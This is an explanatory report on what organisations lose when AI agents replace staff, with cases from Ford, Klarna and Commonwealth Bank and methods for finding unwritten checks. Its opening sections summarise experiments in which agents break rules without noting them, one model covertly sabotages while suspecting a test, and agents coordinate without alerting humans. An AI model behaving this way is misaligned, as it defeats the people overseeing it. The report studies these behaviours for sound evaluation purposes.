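People did some checks only rarely because they took so much time. Australia's compliance officers, for example, could investigate only a small share of the discrepancies. An agent that wrote to employers and read the payslips might be fast enough to investigate all of them. The pension office could also have an agent confirm every change of account with the pensioner, using the telephone number already on file, so the check would no longer depend on which clerk opened the request.

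Agents also leave written reasons that an auditor can search. Okamoto and colleagues examined more than 6,000 violations and found that the agent mentioned the rule in its reasoning in 96% of them. A search would miss the others, which made up 1.6% to 7.4% of a model's violations. Mistral and Qwen 3.5 had the highest shares, although they were among the four most compliant models. An office therefore has to test separately how often a model breaks rules and how easy its violations are to find.

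Agents can check one another's work. In the Avalon-M1 research, the share of team runs that included a review rose from 40% to 67% over the course of training. One reviewer recalculated a design for an optical component and found that it failed every optical requirement, contrary to its designer's report. Another reviewer's correction of a colleague's chemistry was wrong. All these agents ran on the same model, so they may also share blind spots.

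### From simulated offices to real ones

A simulation usually presents a scandal in a few pages. Rivasseau's agent saw the fraud, the injury and the order to delete evidence in about ten messages. In a real bank, the same facts might be scattered across thousands of files over several months, and an agent that handled one request at a time might never connect them. Real agents could therefore be less likely than simulated ones to refuse or to raise false alarms.

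Models may also behave differently when they suspect a test. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned that it might be in a test in 12 of the 20 runs of the sabotage scenario. It interfered secretly in seven of those 12 runs and in four of the other eight. That difference is too small to show whether the suspicion affected its behavior.

The AI tests often used few runs. GPT-5.2's perfect score in Rivasseau's test came from ten runs of one scenario, so the true rate for that scenario could be as low as about 70%. The human results are also limited, because the people who refused to cheat on die rolls were strangers giving up small sums, and employees who might lose their jobs could be more obedient.

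These failure rates may not apply to models released since the experiments. The newest models tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, were current in mid-2026, but many of the others were already a year or two old when researchers tested them. Some weaknesses may have disappeared, but improvement on one test does not necessarily extend to another, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's two very different results suggest.

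Zarov and colleagues based their simulated oversight scenarios on a real incident in July 2026, in which separate AI agents coordinated through an improvised message board and none alerted a human.

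## What have companies found after replacing staff with AI?

Since 2024, a few large companies have publicly described what they lost when staff left, which an experiment in a simulated office cannot show. They usually did so because they had changed their plans and had to explain why.

Rehiring staff doesn't always mean that a safeguard was lost. Suppose the pension office gives its work to an agent and later brings back two clerks. The office may have been short of capacity, so that unanswered requests piled up. The quality of its service may have fallen, with replies that were prompt but confusing. Or it may have lost a safeguard, so that pensions went to thieves. The headline about rehired clerks would be the same in all three cases.

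### Ford and its "gray beards"

On June 24, 2026, Ford executives told reporters that the carmaker had hired 350 veteran engineers to deal with its quality problems. TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short* quotes chief operating officer Kumar Galhotra as saying that Ford "had been relying more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who heads vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly expected that "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements" would produce a high-quality product.

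Engineers know more than the design requirements their company writes down. Those who have worked on several generations of a car also know which parts tend to fail and why. Many of them left before Ford could pass that knowledge on to its AI systems, Poon told The Verge, as reported in Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026). Ford made much the same mistake as the hypothetical pension office, whose developers built an agent from the manual.

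Accounts of the hiring differ. Illingworth (2026) writes in *The Work AI Handed Back* that Ford put the engineers back on quality in June, but June is only when the executives talked about it. TTNews, covering their press call, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*, both report that Ford hired them over three years. "Rehired" describes only some of the engineers, because many were former employees but others came from suppliers. In a July statement to Rosenholtz, quoted in *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short*, Ford said it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Promotions may explain why Ford's (2026) press release counts only about 300 engineers hired.

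Ford also probably did not dismiss its experts to make room for AI. A second article from Carscoops traces the shortage of experts to a 2019 restructuring that cut 7,000 jobs to make Ford less bureaucratic. By that account, the experts were already leaving, and AI failed to replace them.

Ford is still the clearest corporate example of a lost safeguard, because these engineers prevented defects that could reach drivers. Rogelberg puts the cost of Ford's recalls at $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024. Carscoops reports that defects in the redesigned Super Duty truck cost about $1 billion in 2023, as Ford slowed production and held finished trucks for inspection by hand. But Ford has not said how many of these faults an experienced engineer would have caught. Carscoops gives one example, in which a specialist's team found a faulty part in an Explorer's manual tailgate closure during testing, but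 it is unclear whether an automated check had missed it.

Freed from daily production schedules, Ford's veteran engineers now retrain the AI tools and run mandatory weekly design reviews. Ford has made part of an unwritten check a documented requirement, but what the engineers notice in the reviews still depends on who attends.

Ford rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey by the research firm JD Power, but this is weaker evidence than it looks that the veterans improved quality. The survey covers only the first 90 days of ownership, and JD Power (2026) found that quality had improved across the industry. Ford had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams under one manager and replaced about two thirds of their senior leaders. Ford remains the most recalled carmaker in America. Galhotra reasonably calls recalls a "lagging indicator", since a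 car recalled this year may have been designed long before the veterans arrived.

Ford has kept using AI for inspection. More than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check hose and electrical connections, among other things, and alert a worker to any fault so that it can be fixed before the part moves on. Ford can tell the system exactly what to look for because a hose is either connected or not, but it can't do that for a design weakness that nobody has listed.

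### Klarna kept its AI assistant

The AI assistant at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, still does most of the work it took over. Commentators nevertheless often cite Klarna as a firm that replaced its staff with AI and regretted it.

In February 2024 Klarna announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million customer service chats in its first month, two thirds of the total, and resolved them in less than two minutes on average. Finextra reports that chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski compared this to the work of 700 employees. If that comparison is right, each employee would have handled more than 150 chats every working day, so most of the chats must have been short and simple.

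Klarna stopped hiring for more than a year, and its workforce shrank from 5,000 to 3,800 as people left. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". Klarna began a trial of what he called an "Uber-type of setup", in which people log in from home to answer customers.

PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* reports that Klarna hoped the trial's new recruits would eventually replace the few thousand human agents it hired through outside firms. The trial was not meant to take work back from the AI. A spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that, apart from hiring these freelancers, Klarna would still not replace employees who left. Siemiatkowski also promised that customers could always reach a person.

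At that point the assistant was still handling two thirds of inquiries, according to Customer Experience Dive. Klarna said response times had improved by 82% since launch and customers came back with the same problem 25% less often. By early 2026 the company estimated that the assistant did the work of more than 850 full-time agents, according to Sacra's *Klarna Monetizes Premium Human Support*. The handover has therefore lasted about two years, with people as a second channel.

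The drop in repeat problems is the best of this evidence because it concerns what happened to customers after the chat. However, the figure comes from Klarna itself, and customers who give up also don't come back. As far as its chief executive's words show, Klarna lost quality of service. None of the figures shows whether human agents used to notice other things, such as a borrower in serious trouble or a thief using someone else's account.

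Siemiatkowski says in Sequoia Capital's *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work* that the assistant succeeded because Klarna gave it clear instructions and good documentation, as it would a new employee. Sequoia is an investor in Klarna and has reason to favor this explanation, but it is plausible. Documentation can cover most of what a customer needs to know about a late refund, though it covered much less of what Ford's engineers knew.

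IBM reports a similar success with questions from its own staff. Its AskHR agent answers 94% of them without passing them to a person, according to an IBM case study cited by Illingworth. This figure measures how seldom a person gets involved, so a wrong answer about parental leave counts toward the 94% if the employee believes it. IBM also announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. Its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, said this included "all these jobs that we're being told AI can do".

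### Commonwealth Bank of Australia miscounted its calls

In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot, an AI system that answers phone calls. The bank said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The Finance Sector Union replied that calls were rising, and that the bank was offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the dispute to the workplace tribunal in August, according to Bloomberg's *Commonwealth Bank Reverses Job Cuts Decision Over AI Chatbots*.

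The bank reversed the cuts on August 21. It admitted an "error" and said its assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations", according to HRD's *CBA reverses AI-triggered employee layoffs*. The 45 employees could keep their jobs, move to other roles at the bank or leave.

Even without the union's evidence, the bank's figure of 2,000 fewer calls a week looks too small to justify replacing 45 people. It works out to about 44 calls a week per person, or nine a day, and these were probably the quickest calls because the bot was meant to take simple queries. The bank's and the union's claims about call volume could both be true, because the bot could take 2,000 calls a week while demand grew by more than that.

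The cut left the bank short of capacity. Nothing in the dispute suggests that the bot let through a fraud or gave customers harmful advice. The case also shows why it helps to challenge a cut early. The employees who answered the phones knew the bank's account was incomplete, and they could still contest it through their union and a tribunal. The bank reversed the decision within weeks, so it probably lost little of their knowledge, whereas Ford spent three years recruiting.

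Illingworth argues that Ford, IBM and Commonwealth Bank all counted what automation produced and overlooked the work people had been absorbing. This describes Ford well, but some of the work overlooked at Commonwealth Bank was overtime, which any payroll system records.

### What the rehiring surveys measure

Surveys suggest that many employers have second thoughts about replacing staff with AI, but estimates of how many vary. Careerminds, a company that helps employers manage layoffs, surveyed 600 human resources professionals in February 2026, all of whom had made layoffs in the previous year. Its report *AI-led layoffs* (2026) found that, among companies that had cut jobs because of AI, 32.7% had since rehired for between a quarter and half of the posts and 35.6% had rehired for more than half, a total of about 68%.

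The staffing firm Robert Half found a rate less than half as high in a survey of more than 2,000 US hiring managers. Its report *Navigating the AI era* states that 32% of those who had eliminated positions after adopting AI had since added them back. The two firms questioned different people and worded the result differently, so neither figure is a reliable estimate for employers in general.

Robert Half's 32% figure applies only to hiring managers who had cut posts, but retellings have made it sound larger. Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* reports it as "3 in 10 employers", and Illingworth as 32% of US hiring managers. If a quarter of the managers had cut posts, for example, 32% of them would be 8% of the whole sample.

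Careerminds made a similar mistake with costs. Its heading is "75% of organizations found AI redundancies cost more than they saved", but in its data only 30.9% lost money, while 42.4% broke even and 26.7% came out ahead.

Regret is an even looser measure. Only 8.4% of the Careerminds respondents would repeat the process unchanged, yet 21.4% said AI had fully replaced the roles with no operational issues. So at least 13% of the sample would change something despite reporting no operational issues. They might have wanted better severance pay or a slower timetable.

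Some answers in the Careerminds survey relate more directly to safeguards. 32.9% of respondents said they had lost critical skills and expertise, and 54.6% said the technology needed more human oversight than they had expected. A Canadian survey by Robert Half is more useful because it asked hiring managers why they had restored jobs. HR Reporter's *'AI correction hires' on the rise as Canadian employers reverse course* gives their answers, and respondents could choose more than one.

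| Reason for restoring the post | Share | What was probably missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI needed more oversight and quality control than expected | 38% | Quality, perhaps a safeguard |
| Business demand grew | 38% | Capacity |
| The role involved relationships that AI couldn't replicate | 37% | Quality |
| Teams did not adopt the AI tools fully or consistently | 37% | Capacity |
| The role needed institutional knowledge or context | 36% | Quality or a safeguard |
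| Productivity gains were smaller than expected | 35% | Capacity |
| Risk or compliance concerns emerged without a person in the role | 35% | A safeguard |
| Remaining staff suffered burnout or strain | 33% | Capacity |

About a third of these managers therefore gave a reason that clearly concerns safeguards. They had not necessarily had an incident, since a manager might choose that answer after a serious fraud or just after an uncomfortable meeting with the legal department.

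The sponsors also have something to sell. Robert Half supplies staff, and Careerminds ends its report by promoting workforce-planning software. This affects which questions they ask and which results they put in headings, though it doesn't make their numbers false. Fortune (2026) reports a study by the research firm Gartner in which job cuts were about equally common at companies with high and low returns from AI, so cutting jobs was a poor guide to whether the technology had paid off.

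Such surveys can easily miss successes. Careerminds questioned only people who had made layoffs, so its survey might leave out a company that shrank as Klarna did, by not replacing people who left. The surveys also miss employers that lost a safeguard without noticing, because those employers have no reason to regret anything or to rehire.

Restored jobs don't necessarily go back to the people who held them. The research firm Forrester expects companies to reverse half of the layoffs attributed to AI, but to refill the jobs offshore or at much lower pay, according to TNW's *Employers are quietly rehiring the people AI replaced*.

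### What data would reveal a lost safeguard?

An employer's recorded error count can fall when it loses a safeguard. Suppose 100 faulty requests reach a pension office each month. Clerks catch and record 90 of them, so ten people are harmed. If an agent replaces the clerks and catches only 60, the monthly report will show a third fewer faults, but 40 people will be harmed.

The office would do better to count actual harms per 10,000 cases before and after the change. It could have investigators re-examine a random sample of finished cases without knowing whether a clerk or the agent decided each one. Because a sample would usually miss harms as rare as the pension fraud, the office would also need several months of outside reports, such as complaints from pensioners and cases from the police.

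The companies could publish more specific evidence. Ford could report how many faults its weekly reviews find in designs that the AI tools had already passed, and how dangerous those faults were. It could also compare recalls by each vehicle's design year, which would remove most of the lag that Galhotra describes. Klarna could send a random share of similar inquiries to people and compare wrong refunds, account thefts and complaints that customers won. Without random selection, people would look worse than the AI because they now get the harder inquiries.

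Most employers that replace staff with AI cannot compare the new process with the old one because they never measured how much harm the old one let through. They have to collect those figures while the staff are still doing the work.

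## How can an organization find its undocumented checks before the change?

People often perform checks they can't describe, so asking staff to list their checks will miss many of them. An organization can also watch the work, review cases that nearly went wrong, search its records and plant faulty cases. It has to do most of this while the current staff are still there.

### Watching the work

At the invented pension office, an observer could sit beside a clerk for a few days, write down everything she does that the manual doesn't mention, and ask her about it soon afterwards. She can answer "Why did you put that one aside?" much more easily than "How do you spot fraud?"

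Notes like these can also improve later interviews. *Exploring everyday work as a dynamic non-event and adaptations to manage safety* turned observations of anesthesia teams into timelines of complicated but ordinary operations, then asked experts to reflect on them. Such interviews bring up adjustments that staff make every day and would never think of as incidents.

The observer needs to watch more than one kind of employee. *Stepwise development of a simulation environment for operating room teams* divided a spinal operation into 21 small steps for surgeons, 20 for nurses and 22 for anesthetists. Surgeons and nurses shared 18 steps, but anesthetists shared only five with either group. Similarly, an observer who watched only the pension office's clerks could miss a mailroom worker who notices the same handwriting on letters from three different pensioners.

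An observer is likely to miss rare events. The clerk's phone calls stop a fraud about once every two months, so an observer in the office for two weeks would have only about a one-in-five chance of seeing one stopped. People also tend to follow the manual more closely when watched, which hides the habits the observer is looking for.

### Asking about near-misses

Interviews can cover older cases. Gary Klein's *Critical Decision Method* recounts how he and two colleagues developed the interview method of that name in 1988, in a project with fire commanders for the US Army's research institute. The interviewer asks for a real, unusual case in which the person's judgment made a difference, listens to the story once, then draws up a timeline and marks each point where the person could have acted differently. They go through the story again with more detailed questions about what the person noticed,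 what they expected to happen next, and what a new colleague would have missed. The interviewer then changes the facts and asks, for example, whether the clerk would still have called if the letter had been handwritten.

The cases should be unusual because, as Klein and MacGregor (1988) explain in *Knowledge Elicitation of Recognition-Primed Decision Making*, any trained person can handle most of what an expert does. Expertise therefore shows mainly in rare problems that textbooks don't cover.

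An undocumented check may rely on a combination of signs. Miletello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses Patient Assessment Skills*, studied how nurses in neonatal intensive care recognize the beginnings of NEC, a dangerous bowel disease. Any baby on the unit is likely to show each early sign at some point. Experienced nurses track the signs over time and notice when they cluster, but the teaching literature gave new nurses little guidance on how to do this. The pension clerk may also be reacting to a combination, since a typed email, an online bank and a new mobile number are each harmless alone. An interviewer who asked about them one at a time could conclude that none of them matters.

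Choosing whom to interview is difficult. Klein and MacGregor warn that senior people may be too busy and that the most skilled may dislike talking about their work. Organizations also tend to judge expertise by rank or years of service. Experts may avoid contradicting one another in public, which is a good reason to interview them separately.

The method depends on memory, and people tend to remember the cases in which they turned out to be right. It also relies on people having a story to tell, and a check that works so smoothly that there are never any near misses may not produce one.

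### How much experts leave out

The critical decision method is a form of cognitive task analysis, a family of techniques for drawing out the knowledge and judgment behind skilled work. Researchers in surgery have measured how much these techniques add to what experts describe on their own.

For *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues asked ten trauma surgeons how to insert a shunt, a temporary tube, into the main artery of the thigh. Surgeons who described the procedure unaided omitted nearly 70% of the necessary decisions. A structured interview with one surgeon, chosen at random, produced a more complete and accurate account than the other nine gave, though a single interview is weak evidence for the technique.

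In a similar experiment, *The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), researchers filmed three experts teaching an emergency procedure that opens the airway through the neck. On average, the experts left out 71% of the facts a learner needed, 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. When interviewed later, they recalled 20 of the 46 steps without help and 31 with structured questions, which still left out about a third. The true share may be higher, because the list of 46 steps came from interviews with surgeons and could not include a step that none of them mentioned.

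Asking more people helps, especially with finding decision points. *Task analysis method for procedural training curriculum development* studied how doctors place a catheter in a large vein, starting with published instructions and one interview, then surveying 13 more practitioners. The survey added no new steps, but it supplied most of the 39 decision points. Video can also help people remember what they do. In *Dissecting cardiac surgery*, nine experts watched clips of heart bypass operations, and their interviews yielded 33 decision points, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. The pension office could similarly replay a recording of a clerk's screen.

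Some evidence suggests that knowledge recovered in this way improves performance. In *The Effectiveness of a Cognitive Task Analysis Informed Curriculum to Increase Self-Efficacy*, Campbell, Tirapelle and colleagues (2011) randomly assigned 26 trainees to an ordinary course on the airway procedure or to one based on interviews with six experts. Trainees on the interview-based course scored 17.75 out of 19 when performing the procedure on a model, compared with 15.14 for the others. But the scoring checklist came from the same interviews as the course, and its trainees had practiced with a version of the checklist. The two groups' scores on a written test did not differ significantly.

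These percentages probably don't carry over to offices. A surgical procedure has an agreed sequence of steps, and a surgeon soon sees whether it worked. A clerk who distrusts a request may never find out if she was right, so it's harder for her to know which habits are worth mentioning.

### Searching the logs

Most case-handling software records who opened a case, what they did and when. Process mining software uses these records to reconstruct the routes that cases took. Analysts can then compare those routes with the one in the manual.

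Under the pension office's manual, clerks open a request, check identity, change the account and close the request. The analysts would look for detours, such as a clerk passing a request to a colleague when the manual has no such step. They would also look for delays, such as a request that stays open for three days when most close in ten minutes, and for reversals, where a clerk changes an account and then changes it back. They could also match requests against the telephone system's records. If clerks regularly called pensioners soon after opening their requests, the records would reveal the unwritten check even if nobody had mentioned it.

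Analysts can't tell from the log why the pattern occurs, so they have to ask the clerks about a sample of these cases. A clerk may have delayed a case because she was uneasy about it, or only because she was at lunch. Developers often remove unusual cases as noise when they prepare old records for training an AI agent, so anyone looking for tacit checks should examine those cases first.

Logs are useful because they cover every case for years, including the rare ones. But they don't record what a clerk thinks or discusses in person, or the errors she corrects before entering the data, such as a wrong date.

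### Starting from the harm

Unlike the methods so far, which begin with what people do, hazard analysis begins with what the organization wants to prevent. Analysts then ask what prevents it now. Engineers use hazard analysis for aircraft and chemical plants, and a version called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, developed by the engineer Nancy Leveson, suits office work quite well. For each action in a process, analysts ask when taking or omitting it would be harmful, and what would happen if it came too early or too late.

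Changing a pensioner's bank account details is harmful if a thief made the request, and so is leaving them unchanged if the old account has closed. A change made a day late can send a month's pension to the closed account. Asking about late changes might reveal that clerks handle these requests first in the week before payday, although no document tells them to.

The analysts then list every known safeguard against each harm. Sometimes these safeguards can't explain why the harm has been so rare. Suppose similar offices report about six attempts a year by thieves using genuine stolen details. The documented identity check can't stop these thieves, yet the pension office has lost money to only one of them in two years. Something else is probably stopping the others, so the analysts know to ask about this kind of case.

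In a hazard analysis, participants can identify only the harms they can imagine. They may also count safeguards that exist only on paper, such as review by a supervisor who has not rejected anything for years.

### Planting faulty cases

An organization can test what a process actually catches by placing seeded cases, which have known faults, among real ones to see whether anyone notices. Airports do this with software that adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a passenger's bag.

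Suppose the pension office inserts 50 faulty requests over three months, and the old process catches 41. The testers then recheck those 41 using only the manual and the software's built-in checks. These documented controls catch 23, so the other 18 catches came from unwritten practice. An agent that only followed the manual would therefore stop 23 of the 50 while complying with every rule.

A tester can also follow up on the 18 cases by asking the clerk the same day what made her stop, while she still remembers. The nine faults that nobody caught show where an agent could improve on the old process.

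With only 50 cases, the true share of such faults that unwritten practice catches could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. The result also depends on which faults the testers chose. If they had planted more expired documents, the documented controls would have looked better. The office should therefore report results separately for each kind of fault and base the cases on real frauds and errors, including those at other offices.

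A seeded request must never move real money or expose a real person's details. The office can invent pensioners, give them bank accounts that it controls and block the payments. Someone outside the team must be able to identify a test immediately, so that nobody reports it to the police as a real crime. Somebody also has to answer the telephone number in each invented file. Otherwise the clerk's call would reach nobody, and the test would miss the check it was meant to find.

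Managers should tell staff and their representatives in advance that tests will take place, how long they will last and what the results are for, but not which cases are false. They should also promise not to use the results to judge individuals. Staff who discovered secret tests would have less reason to trust managers while the office is asking them to explain what they know, even if such tests might show more natural behavior at first.

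Staff who expect tests may check requests more carefully than usual, which would make the old process seem better than it is and might make genuine pensioners wait longer. Keeping tests rare helps limit this, and 50 among 30,000 requests is only one in 600. The office can also compare how often clerks telephone real pensioners before and after the announcement. If the calls double, the 41 catches probably overstate how well the old process normally works. Testers should also vary the cases, because clerks will soon recognize invented files that were all created in the same week.

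### How many checks are still missing?

Suppose Team A and Team B search the office separately and don't compare notes. Team A lists 24 tacit checks and Team B lists 20, with 12 on both lists. Team B has found half of Team A's checks. If it has also found half of all the checks in the office, its own 20 must be half of the total, so the total is 40. The general calculation is

24 × 20 / 12 = 40.

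Together the teams have found 32 different checks (24 + 20 − 12), so about eight are missing. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting how many marked fish turn up in the next.

The estimate assumes that every check is equally easy to find, which is almost certainly wrong. Both teams will find the obvious ones, which inflates the overlap and makes the estimate too low. Suppose ten of the 12 shared checks were so obvious that any team would have found them. Among the harder checks, Team A found 14 and Team B found ten, with two in common. The same calculation then gives 14 × 10 / 2 = 70 harder checks, or 80 in all, so the teams would have missed 48 checks instead of eight. An overlap of two is too small for a reliable estimate, but the example shows how far off the simple calculation can be.

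The estimated total can also be too high if Team A only interviews people and Team B only searches logs, because they will tend to find different kinds of check and their lists will overlap little. It is better for both teams to use the same mix of methods with different staff. They also have to agree on when two descriptions refer to the same check.

Any such estimate leaves out checks that neither team could have found. The office should therefore read "about eight" as "at least several", and should not assume it has finished when interviews stop producing new checks. Li and Zhao similarly warn that, with their own method, a list that has stopped growing reflects the cases people have met so far and may still be incomplete.

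### Why staff may keep quiet

All these methods work better if the staff want to help, but they may be reluctant to explain their jobs if the people asking plan to abolish those jobs.

In *When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether people are less willing to share their knowledge with AI systems than with other professionals. They gave 61 professionals a simulated task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager. Software then extracted reusable knowledge from their answers, reasoning and conversations with simulated coworkers. Of the 31 participants told the knowledge was for other professionals, 30 agreed to share it, compared with 23 of the 30 told it was for AI systems. Five people in the AI group mentioned a fear of being replaced, compared with one in the other group.

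Participants in the AI group also expected to be more willing to share if they were given credit, or if they could correct or withdraw their contributions. Both effects were stronger than in the other group. Still, about three quarters of the AI group agreed to share without either promise. They were giving an imaginary company the product of about an hour's work, so staff whose own jobs are at stake may be much more reluctant.

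A larger experiment, reported in *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025), was more closely tied to participants' income. It surveyed 1,039 American workers, many of whom earned extra money by answering surveys. Over 80% said they knew things about dealing with clients and managing projects that their firm's documents and training didn't cover. *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, describes a later version with 971 participants. Half watched a video explaining that records of people's work, including their survey answers, can train AI. Of these, 41% turned down $10 for the use of their past answers, compared with 25% of those who watched a video without that explanation.

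Cullen and colleagues argue that it is rational for workers to withhold what they know. What a clerk reveals this year improves the AI that could do her job next year, which weakens her position when she next negotiates her pay. If she expects this, she holds back, and both her work and the AI are worse as a result. In some versions of their model, even the employer is worse off than if it had promised not to train AI on its employees' work.

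Of the workers who had seen the explanation, 70% favored a right to sell their own data when asked about possible remedies. The model suggests that such a right could backfire. If two clerks know the same thing, the office needs to buy it from only one of them, so each weakens the other's bargaining position, and in the extreme case they get nothing. If they bargain together, the office must deal with both or go without the knowledge. This argument applies best to widely shared know-how. A clerk who is the only person performing a check has no competitor, and the office has more to lose if she retires without explaining it.

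*Creating AI Coworkers* (Cullen and Perez-Truglia, 2026) describes a trial at a large consulting firm that is inviting about 5,000 employees to train AI agents on their own knowledge. Half of them can earn recognition, help with promotion, and intellectual property they can keep if they leave. The trial is due to end in July 2027 and has no published results yet.

An organization that promises workers the right to withdraw their contributions may struggle to honor it. *Expertise capture in workplace AI* (Ekelhart, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service worker who replaces an AI's answer with an approved exception for a customer in hardship. The system logs the correction, and a quality team turns it into a model answer. That answer may then become training data for the assistant and, eventually, its successor. The organization can delete the written example if it has kept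 track of the copies, but once a model has been trained on it, nobody can reliably remove only that worker's contribution.

This affects safety as well as fairness. If the law on hardship changes, the office has to find and correct everything that depends on the old exception, so it should store each check as separate text, with a record of who supplied it, when and why.

### Turning a check into something an agent can use

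Companies have started to package their employees' know-how as "agent skills", sets of instructions and examples that an agent loads when it needs them. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) describes 87 such skills at Yahoo, where Bakal works. In a survey, 67 engineers estimated that they saved an average of 2.6 hours a week, but this figure doesn't measure whether the agents made fewer dangerous mistakes.

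Safeguards are easy to leave out of such instructions. Bakal cites a study of 2,303 instruction files for coding agents, only 14.5% of which set any limits for governance or security. Pasting every discovered check into one long file would also be a mistake. Bakal cites other research that found that poorly organized instruction files made agents less successful and raised their running costs by more than 20%.

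To work out what each instruction should contain, Li and Zhao suggest that staff compare a case in which a rule worked with a similar case in which it failed, and look for the one difference that explains the failure. At the pension office, the rule "change the account if the identity check succeeds" works when a pensioner has moved to a new bank and fails when a thief has the same documents. The difference that matters is who sent the request. The typed email is a clue, but the file doesn't show who that was. The agent therefore needs an answer from the pensioner, and the office has to decide how to get it.

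| How to keep the check | Example at the pension office | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| A rule | Hold any change of account that comes within 60 days of a change of telephone number. | The warning sign is always in the records. |
| A required question | Ask the pensioner, on the number already in the file, whether he requested the change. | Everyone knows which fact matters, but the file doesn't contain it. |
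| An escalation trigger | Pass the request to a clerk if nobody has reached the pensioner within two days. | The agent can tell that it has no answer. |
| A retained human task | A clerk makes the call and judges whether the person sounds confused or pressured. | The judgment depends on signs that staff can't fully describe. |

One check may need several of these forms. Li and Zhao propose that staff ask, after each new failure, whether an existing question explains it. If one does, the office may only need to adjust a limit. Otherwise, it has to add a question.

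### What gets lost in the writing

Thieves can learn a written rule and plan around it. If the office always calls the phone number on file, a thief will change that number first, then wait before asking for the account change. The 60-day rule in the table addresses this, but a thief who learned of it would wait 61 days. The clerk was harder to plan for because she had no fixed rule.

A check can also lose its purpose when it is written down as a question. Asked "Did you request this change?", a pensioner whose nephew is standing beside him says yes. The experienced clerk might have chatted with him for a minute and heard that something was wrong, but her successor has no reason to listen for that if the procedure requires only a yes or no.

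Training an AI on examples avoids some of this, because nobody has to put the skill into words. Ekelhart and colleagues cite a study of more than 5,000 customer support workers whose AI assistant had learned from the conversations of successful colleagues. Productivity rose by 15% on average, and novices gained the most. But the assistant learned from patterns that came up often. A fraud that appears once in 20,000 requests gives a model very little to learn from, so the office would have to add examples of it deliberately.

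If the agent sends the clerk only odd requests, she will gradually lose her sense of what is normal, and her replacement will never acquire it. Marx and colleagues propose "intentional inefficiency", in which a system occasionally gives people work that it could do itself. They have not tested the idea, but the office could easily try it by sending the clerk a random sample of ordinary requests along with the suspicious ones.

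Delay and refusal are the hardest checks to convert. An instruction to "wait when you feel uneasy" doesn't help an agent that lacks a reliable equivalent of unease, and an instruction to refuse improper orders leaves open who decides what is improper. The office can still protect the conditions that made these checks possible. For example, it could let a few named employees hold any payment for two days before they have to give a reason. It would need to record how often they do so and whose payments they hold, to detect any prejudice.

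## What can running the old and new processes side by side prove?

Once the pension office has turned the clerk's checks into instructions for an agent, it needs to know whether the agent performs them. It can test this by running the clerks and the agent in parallel, starting in shadow mode, where only the clerks' decisions take effect. This quickly reveals faulty data and everyday mistakes, but it is much worse at showing whether the agent would stop a rare fraud.

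### Setting up a fair comparison

The agent should receive each request in its original form, as soon as it arrives. If the office copies cases from its database at the end of the day, the agent will see forms that clerks have already corrected, such as the one from Chicago with the day and month reversed. It may also see what a clerk wrote after telephoning the pensioner.

Testers can also let later knowledge into the test when they choose the cases. *DEPLOYR*, which describes software for running prediction models on live hospital records, warns of test sets that leave out patients for reasons nobody could have known at the time. The pension office would make this mistake if it left out requests that the sender later withdrew, since some of those senders may have been thieves who gave up.

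The clerk and the agent should not see each other's answers. A clerk who knows that the agent has approved a request has a reason to check it less closely, and an agent that can read the clerk's decision may copy it.

Managers also need to write down, before the run starts, which results would let the agent go live and which would stop it. The people judging the results have often built the agent or promised its savings, and they can easily explain away early failures, as TSB's managers did. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small example of setting such criteria in advance. Wu, an independent researcher, built a program that checks the output of an AI agent system for plausible but false content. The program monitors a system with one operator and decides no cases, but an office could copy the procedure.

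Before reading any of the shadow data, Wu set three conditions for taking the program out of shadow mode. No recurring false alarm could remain unfixed, the program had to have either caught a confirmed problem or raised no alarms, and it had to use almost no resources on ordinary days. On its first run, it raised a false alarm about star ratings that appeared in about ten sources. The alarm would have recurred every day, but Wu fixed it. The program then raised no alarms for 26 days and went live. It also raised none in the 12 live days that counted. Wu's rules treated a period without alarms as an absence of evidence, so this could not be reported as a perfect record.

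When the clerk and the agent disagree, an experienced person should judge the case without knowing which of them gave which answer. The office has to put both answers in the same format first, because an agent's tidy explanation is easy to recognize. The judge needs more time and information than the clerk or the agent had, including permission to call the pensioner, and must be allowed to answer "both wrong" or "impossible to tell".

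The judge should also examine a random sample of the cases on which the clerk and the agent agreed, since both may have made the same mistake. This is especially likely if the agent learned from the clerks' past decisions.

Finally, the office should measure how often clerks agree with one another, and how often the agent gives the same answer when it handles the same request again. If clerks agree with one another on 92% of difficult requests, an agent that agrees with them on 91% matches them about as well as another clerk would.

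### Why a high agreement rate can mislead

Suppose the clerks refuse 300 of 10,000 requests. An agent that approved everything would agree with them 97% of the time and stop nobody. An agent that refused the same 300, but also held 500 genuine requests pending a phone call, would agree only 95% of the time and be much safer. The office should therefore count separately how many of the clerks' refusals the agent would have approved and how many of their approvals it would have refused or held.

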